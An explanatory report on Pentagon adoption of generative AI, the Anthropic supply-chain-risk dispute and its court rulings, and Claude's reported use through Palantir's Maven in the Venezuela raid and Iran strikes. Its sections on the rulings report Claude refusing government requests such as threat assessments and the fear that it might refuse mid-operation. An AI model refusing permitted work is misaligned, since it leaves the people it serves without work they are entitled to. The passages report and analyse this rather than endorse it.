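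It also casts doubt on a claim Michael made in June. He said 1.5 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from just 80,000 AI users in December, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. If 1.5 million people each wrote one prompt a day, they would write 57 million in less than six weeks. Michael was probably giving the number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil, since the Pentagon's official total eleven days later was 1.6 million. His December figure is also odd, because some 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT by the time it closed, though he may have counted only people who were active that month. Some of GenAI.mil's growth must have come from people who already used a military chatbot and had to switch.

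Staff are also under pressure to use it. Hegseth told the whole workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). One official told Vincent in September that team members must run each piece of work through AI at least once before submitting it. The official wanted people to learn, which is sensible enough, but such a rule raises the number of users whether or not the work gets better.

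The number of agents is the least reliable of these figures. CDAO said "hundreds of thousands" in June without defining an agent, and about a week later Stanley said more than 100,000 custom agents. Another official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent, "I can't build agents," and complained that other software can't connect to the platform and that the platform can't work inside their inbox. Most likely, people are using the word differently. The Pentagon may be counting every chatbot that someone has set up with saved instructions, whereas the official wanted a program that could act across several systems.

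These numbers measure how widely GenAI.mil is used, not whether its answers are accurate. They also don't measure use in combat, because GenAI.mil is separate from the classified systems where the Pentagon uses models for intelligence and warfighting.

The Pentagon's evidence that GenAI.mil helps is mostly anecdotal. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) describes a task force the Pentagon formed in May to place AI specialists in military units. Its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that another agent cut a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These savings are plausible, since language models are good at drafting and sorting text. But Hetrick is describing his own team's successes, and he gave no error rates. His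 team also builds on other military software, so GenAI.mil may not account for all of the savings.

Users disagree about how useful the site is. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some early users praised it for writing memos, slides and award packages but doubted that it could do much more. The official who couldn't build agents told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the platform's limits matter as much as the quality of its models.

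### What "military-tuned" means

Vincent didn't explain what "military-tuned" meant for the models that reached Pentagon staff in September 2026. AI developers usually use "fine-tuning" to mean training a finished model further on specialised examples, which changes its weights. A reader could easily assume that staff had received a version of ChatGPT trained on war plans.

Public descriptions of ChatGPT Mil suggest an office tool similar to the commercial version. OpenAI keeps the two separate, the data stays inside the government's environment, and the company doesn't use that data to train its public models. In its launch notice, the Pentagon calls ChatGPT Mil "a familiar commercial experience". Its main features are chat, files, projects and custom versions that users set up for particular jobs. Grok for Government adds a choice of reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks", which would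 also be useful in an office.

No public evidence shows that GenAI.mil's models have broader knowledge or better reasoning than the commercial versions. OpenAI and the other companies may have changed how the models answer military questions, or how often they refuse. Deeper changes are also possible, because the 2025 contracts allow the companies to refine models for the Pentagon.

### Testing and oversight

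The Pentagon tests the platform's security. A former defense official who took part in such tests told Nextgov that preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil is "arduous". DISA builds the environment, and the National Security Agency then looks for ways that an attacker might get in or the model might get out. A chatbot could pass these security tests and still misread a regulation.

Much less is public about whether the models give correct answers. In August 2025 the Pentagon's AI office declined to explain how it had vetted the four companies' models before awarding their contracts. An official said only that it was using "risk management practices", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. A year later, Michael said that users of the Maven Smart System liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and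 found Grok "way faster". He was describing users' preferences rather than test results, and he had led the effort to drop Anthropic.

No public audit of GenAI.mil itself appears to exist. The closest thing is *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review covers "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its effort to keep AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. The CDAO leads both the adoption of AI and the oversight of its responsible use. In February 2026 the division in charge of that oversight had filled three of its ten authorised posts. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

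A council that was supposed to coordinate this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, though officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

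GAO also surveyed officials in charge of ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). These proportions are not a reliable guide to GenAI.mil, because the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI and the ten in the survey included tools that identify targets, some of them at an early stage. The staffing problem is more relevant because it affects the whole department.

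An evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General found that delays in issuing basic policy documents had left the role of the Pentagon's AI office unclear. The inspector general began a follow-up in June 2026, but the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) doesn't name any system it will examine.

### Whether to publish test results

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, thinks the military should be more open. He told DefenseScoop that in that job he talked publicly about testing while withholding sensitive details, because "I owe it to people to talk about this." Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that even routine office uses need testing. She says small errors in administrative work can build up and eventually reach an intelligence assessment or a decision that harms civilians.

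In practice, a clerk who knows that a chatbot summarises regulations well but often gets dates wrong can check just the dates. Without that information, the clerk has to either check everything, which uses up the time the chatbot saved, or, worse, trust everything.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have explained publicly in any detail why it doesn't publish test results, but there are plausible reasons. Results from attacks on the models would show an enemy which weaknesses to target. Companies could train their models to do well on a published test without making them any better at the real work. Scores also go out of date when a vendor replaces its model every few months, and an old score might give users false confidence.

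The first of these arguments is strong, but only for security tests. An enemy would gain little from error rates for summarising a travel policy, and the Pentagon could date each score and keep the questions private. Secrecy sometimes goes well beyond what security seems to need. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory sent back completely blacked-out pages when the outlet asked about a $109,490 contract for unclassified generative AI work.

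The Pentagon may soon have more information about its language models that it could publish. In October 2026 it issued contract templates that tell vendors what documentation to provide about their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The templates enforce the Trump administration's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, so the documentation may be of little help in determining how often Gemini makes mistakes on supply forms.

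## The dispute over Claude: who sets the limits on military use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to drop every limit on how the military could use the model. The dispute led to two lawsuits. Both depended partly on the technical question of how much control Anthropic keeps over Claude once the military is running it.

### How the Pentagon runs Claude Gov

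Anthropic keeps very little control over military use of Claude, according to a 27 August 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her account relies mostly on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, so it comes from one side, but the government offered no evidence against it.

Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the model by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its behaviour with set baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once the Pentagon has approved and deployed the model, it doesn't change or get worse on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, send it updates or shut it down. To provide a newer version, Anthropic would have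 to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to install it.

Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or their risk scores either, so it has only its contractual usage policy to limit military use. By January 2026 the policy was fairly permissive. It let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations, analysing foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

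Anthropic controls how it trains each model before delivery, and training can leave a model inclined to refuse some tasks, even on a network that Anthropic can't see. The judges who later ruled on the dispute disagreed partly because some focused on the contract and others on the training.

### The "any lawful use" memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum in which he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all of the department's contracts for AI services. In the same section, he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Anthropic had already heard the demand in its negotiations, but the memorandum made it a rule for the whole department, which left officials much less room to grant an exception.

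Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael had been exchanging emails and draft contract language since early December. Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but Amodei wanted to keep the last two. On weapons, he argued that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He told Michael on 15 January that both limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

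The Pentagon's spokesman denied that the department had any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the local radio station WFMD. If that is right, the two bans would have barely restricted the military in the near term, and the real disagreement was over whether a supplier may impose such bans at all.

Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

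### From the ultimatum to the designations

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government doesn't dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He didn't say Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act.

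Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation would treat it as a danger. They are more compatible than they look, because a military that depends on a product it can't replace has strong reason to worry that the supplier might hold something back. But the threat to use the act is hard to reconcile with the later claim that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its own software, since a government that believed this would not want to force the company to supply more of it.

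Amodei said in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it was asking for. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declaring that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that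 sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. OpenAI signed its replacement deal the same day.

Civilian agencies moved quickly to drop Anthropic. The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the agency that regulates housing finance announced it was ending all use of the company's products. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to use Claude.

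On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Michael had called the company an unacceptable national security threat in a memorandum of 2 March. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

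### Two laws and two courts

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains why the dispute led to two cases. Anthropic could challenge the first designation and the 27 February orders in an ordinary federal trial court, and it chose the one in northern California. Congress requires challenges under the second law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The appeals court was therefore never reviewing Lin's decisions, and the two rulings concern different legal acts.

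| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Mainly the defense secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
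| Ruling | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The law and policy site Just Security describes section 3252 as a narrow power to override normal contracting rules to protect the most sensitive military systems. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across the government. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, normally requires an agency head to obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's top acquisition and information officers, and to give notice, before excluding a supplier. Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent national security interests.

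Anthropic won the first ruling and lost the second. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social media directives. On 8 April a panel of three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered it. They didn't decide whether it was lawful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore go on removing Claude throughout the summer, despite the California injunction.

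### The California ruling

Lin decided the case on the written record, without a trial, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin found direct evidence in what officials wrote. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons that the risk had grown. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions if Anthropic had refused the government's terms without speaking publicly.

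In Lin's view, Anthropic's refusal to sign couldn't explain why the Pentagon called it a risk, partly because of the government's own argument. Government lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, Anthropic would have posed the same risk even if it had signed on 27 February. The two bans had also been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and raised no concern about its supply chain.

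Lin also found that the designation did not fit the wording of section 3252, reading the law as aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The government argued that the company might turn to sabotage, citing its hostile statements and an executive's questions about how the military had used Claude in one operation. Lin found that stubborn bargaining was not a reasonable basis for inferring that Anthropic might sabotage its software.

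Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and his own department require. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but his letters gave no such explanation. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He dated it Monday 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the result the previous Friday.

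The government's technical case also changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, he dropped that claim in his next declaration and discussed only the danger of new versions. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings can't readily be inspected. At a hearing on 30 July, they argued that such models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). Lin answered that the Pentagon does test them, using the scenarios it has in mind, and that it had shown no reason to think the tests inadequate. Her reply was fair given the evidence she had, but it is probably too reassuring in general. Testers can easily find a common refusal, but they may miss one that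 appears only in circumstances nobody thought to try.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because the company didn't learn the factual basis for its designation until it sued. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic lost on a few points. Lin rejected its broader claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. She also made clear that the Pentagon may stop using Claude whenever it likes.

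### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals judges had given a fair idea of their views at the oral argument in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

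Katsas wrote the opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined him. The central step in his reasoning is to apply the word "manipulate" to the way Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that this training manipulates the product's design and operation in the plain sense of the word. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds that Katsas considered such manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk, because Anthropic openly says it does this.

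Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" must refer to something hostile, like the sabotage and malicious functions that begin the list it ends. The majority disagreed. Katsas wrote that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

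The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a model that had refused some government requests might refuse again during an operation, when lives could depend on it. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the refused requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence.

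Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. The majority agreed that the company's public statements were protected speech but found "no causal connection" between them and the designation, concluding that Hegseth acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. On due process, the judges accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly because the war with Iran began within days, and they noted that Anthropic had a chance to respond afterwards, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

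Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she concluded that section 4713 requires the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252, which would make Hegseth's use of it unlawful. PJ Media reports that she accused the majority of stretching the word "manipulate". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* contradicts both accounts, stating that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary almost certainly omits the word "not" by mistake, because that view would have given her a reason to side with the majority.

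The majority's reading of "manipulate" is plausible, since people do use the word without implying bad faith, and "any person" is clearly broader than "an adversary". But every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it also keeps control of the safety software around the models it supplies for classified networks. If training in a refusal counts as manipulation, all of the Pentagon's AI suppliers meet that part of the definition, and only the secretary's judgment about which of them is a serious risk distinguishes them.

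The problem may extend beyond AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by warning a customer that it will cut off service for nonpayment. The firm advises contractors, who would like the power to label companies supply-chain risks to be narrow, but the majority's reasoning doesn't obviously exclude the firm's example. Congress could settle the matter by saying whether "manipulate" requires bad intent.

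### Where the rulings conflict

The two decisions are legally compatible. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 requires a bad motive and section 4713, as he reads it, doesn't. According to Steptoe, Katsas also didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive.

The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on Hegseth's motives. He signed both designations on the same day, over the same dispute, but Lin found that he acted to punish speech, while the majority found that speech played no part in his decision.

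The order of events partly supports the majority. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February as the penalty for rejecting his terms, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and carried out the threat when the deadline arrived. Lin answers that news coverage of the dispute had begun weeks earlier, and that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until then. The orders of 27 February gave her the stronger evidence. If the government had only wanted a reliable supplier, it would not have needed to stop housing regulators from using Claude or to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

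Hegseth probably wanted both to get the contract term and to make an example of a company that had argued with him in public. When motives are mixed, Lin's test requires the government to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The majority's conclusion is easier to understand because it was reviewing only the section 4713 designation, which is narrower and easier to explain as a decision about contracts. Still, "no causal connection" is a surprising description of the record that Lin set out.

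The courts also treated Claude's refusals differently. The majority cited them as evidence of what could go wrong in an operation. Lin treated the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a problem that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix in the commercial version of Claude. Both descriptions are accurate. Refusals by a commercial product are weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaves, but they do show that training can produce refusals that a government customer didn't expect.

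On future models, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply a changed version, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Lin gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over whether to install a new version. Her point seems stronger when the concern is a sudden change, because a static model will keep behaving as it did in testing. Her point doesn't help if the refusal was already there when the Pentagon tested the model and nobody noticed.

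The accounts differ most over the operation that Anthropic had questioned. RedState says Anthropic put news reports into the record that identified it as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit had evidence that Anthropic said a potential operation would break Claude's terms of use. In the California case, an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude. Neither side there disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the 27 February orders that the company had no objection. Michael's own memorandum called the use "clearly permitted" by the existing contract. The courts may have been referring to different episodes. If they meant the same one, the California record gives a milder account of Anthropic's conduct.

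### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The Pentagon's best argument is that in a democracy, the people who decide how to fight should be chosen by voters and limited by Congress and the courts, not by a company nobody elected. Commanders also need to know during an operation that a tool will do any lawful task it is capable of. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this case, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

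Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer with minutes to act could reasonably take the offer as a requirement to ask permission. Michael was probably referring to this when he wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role beyond its usage policy.

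Anthropic's best argument is that its researchers know better than anyone how Claude fails, and they don't think it can choose human targets reliably. Manufacturers often refuse to sell or certify equipment for uses they consider unsafe, without being accused of taking over the customer's business. The Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

This argument is much stronger for weapons, where the question is whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer, than for surveillance. An AI company has no special authority on whether the law gives Americans enough protection from data analysis, which is a political question. Anthropic did raise a technical concern, that Claude might collect more than its user intended, but its main objection was that the law hadn't kept up. Amodei may well be right about that, but he was still asking the Pentagon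 to accept by contract a limit that Congress hadn't enacted.

Even so, the argument from command gives the Pentagon a reason to stop buying Claude but does little to justify a penalty. A general who won't accept a supplier's conditions can turn the supplier down. The harder case is when Claude is built into other companies' products, because it can then reach the military without the Pentagon choosing it. The government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't deal with that risk. She replied that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memorandum, and that existing rules already let the government keep unwanted subcontractors out. If those rules are too weak, a ban limited to military work would be defensible, and the section 4713 designation is closer to such a ban than Hegseth's original order was.

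Anthropic told the court that, without an injunction against the penalties, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by several billion dollars. These are Anthropic's own estimates, made for a lawsuit. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. The government didn't dispute that its actions could frighten other companies into silence.

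Anthropic's lawyers now make much the same point, saying the appeals ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### The removal of Claude and the request for a rehearing

Hegseth's six-month period ended on 27 August, the day Lin ruled, and the 180 days in the chief information officer's memorandum ended on 1 September. The work took longer. Vincent reported that the Pentagon expected to finish with its classified systems by October.

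Removing Claude from contractors' work is more complicated. The designation that survived applies to companies through their contracts. It doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole, as ETV Bharat noted. Companies whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors in October to treat the designation as an active requirement despite the California ruling.

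The ban's exact reach is still unclear. Steptoe wrote in October that the Pentagon hadn't posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do before the ban applies broadly. The firm also noted that the Pentagon had suggested banning Claude from some contractor systems even for work unrelated to a government contract, which may exceed its powers under the 2018 act.

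On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Such requests rarely succeed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because the issues are new and important, one judge dissented, and the result conflicts with the ruling in California. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. But three cases are a small sample, and the judges might prefer not to intervene in a dispute about military supplies so soon after a war began.

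The California case could also reopen. The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction, and both sides asked the appeals court for the western states to wait for the ruling in Washington. In October her permanent injunction was still in force. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to take Claude back, because Lin's order leaves the department free to choose its suppliers. The department has already signed with others.

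## Language models in the Venezuela raid and the Iran war

While the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over contract terms, news outlets reported that the US military had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and in the air war against Iran, which began on 28 February. Both reports involve software made by Palantir, a data company with large Pentagon contracts, and the Iran reports focus on its Maven Smart System. Most of Maven is not a language model, so people can easily credit or blame Claude for work that other software did.

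### How the Maven Smart System works

Maven gathers intelligence on one map and helps staff find targets in it and choose what to strike them with. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

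The process starts by combining drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents in one display. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024, according to Manson. Analysts used to consult several separate systems and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said collecting the data took 97% of his people's time and left 3% for analysing it.

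Image-recognition software then searches the pictures. It is the oldest part of Maven and dates from Google's time on the project. Developers train it to recognise particular kinds of object, and it puts a yellow box around each one it finds in a live video or satellite feed. Human analysts are supposed to check the labels. The software identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time on the Pentagon's data, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

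When a user selects one of these detections as a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it. An algorithm ranks them, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

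The language model came later, when Palantir connected Claude to Maven in late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Al-Monitor (2026) explains that it lets people question the system in ordinary language. An analyst might ask which of last week's truck sightings were close to a known missile depot, and get a written answer instead of searching the map. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections, help interpret what an enemy intends, and suggest courses of action. Other tools built on the model answer questions about uploaded documents and look up the rules for sharing intelligence with allies. These answers can be harder to check than a yellow box, because an analyst can see at once whether the box contains a truck, but may have to reread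 the sources to find a mistake in a summary.

Estimates of how much the language model adds are rough. An unnamed official told Manson that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again, but no published test supports this. Albergotti's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (2026) cites people at Palantir as saying that a language model usually makes up 10% to 20% of a customised application. The best evidence of Maven's effect comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of these exercises took place before Claude was added to Maven, so Claude contributed little or nothing to the largest documented gain. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators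 were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting, because Maven is the more important system.

People check labels, choose the target and the weapon, and give the order. Lawyers and commanders also review proposed targets outside the software. But Maven influences all of these decisions, because it determines which sites people look at first and what information they see about each one.

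### The capture of Maduro

On 13 February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the Maduro raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the claim in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Axios then reported in *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), citing two people with knowledge of the situation, that the military had used Claude during the operation itself, not only in preparing for it. It is not publicly known whether the *Journal* and Axios relied on any of the same sources.

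Neither report establishes what Claude did. Axios could not confirm Claude's role and reported only that the military had previously used the model to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Albergotti wrote that Claude appeared on the screens of officials who were monitoring the raid. That could mean it was summarising messages as they came in, or only that it was available in a program someone had open.

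Albergotti also argues that Claude "played no meaningful role" because the technology isn't good enough yet. He may be right, but he relies on what people at Palantir told him about how their software generally uses language models, not on an account of what happened that night. Claude could also have been a small part of the application and still have mattered, for instance if it had incorrectly summarised a warning about Venezuelan troops.

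Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid involved its software, "indicating that they might not approve if it was". Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael later made a similar accusation under his own name, saying that Palantir had told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question. Anthropic denies discussing specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. In making this accusation, neither official said that the military used Claude in the raid.

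Michael's memorandum in the California lawsuit comes closest to officially confirming that Claude was used in the raid. It accepted that the contract allowed the disputed use of Claude. If that use was in the raid, as news reports in the court file indicate, the government has more or less acknowledged it. Until an official record names the operation, though, the claim is best classed as reported rather than confirmed. The claim is believable because, according to Axios, Claude was the only frontier model available on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time. Details of what Claude contributed to the raid are still withheld.

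### What Centcom has confirmed about Iran

The first strikes on Iran came within hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the military carried out the attack with the help of Claude. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that commands around the world, including Centcom, use the model. According to the article, Centcom uses it for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulating battle scenarios. Centcom declined to comment on specific systems.

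The most quoted phrase in the story, "target identification", is ambiguous. It could mean that Claude proposed places to bomb, summarised reports about a site an analyst was already considering, or turned a typed request for radar stations into a database search. The article also describes the three tasks as Centcom's general uses of Claude. Some retellings are more definite. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, wrote that Centcom had used Claude for all three during the strikes, though exactly how it was used remains unclear.

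*Military Times* reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance "semi-autonomously" and drafted legal justifications for the strikes, but it gives no source for this. The *Washington Post*, which *Military Times* cites for a related claim, reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, but that claim is about the whole system, not Claude specifically. Nothing on the public record shows that Maven's designers used a language model to draft legal paperwork in Iran, though it would be reasonable for them to do so.

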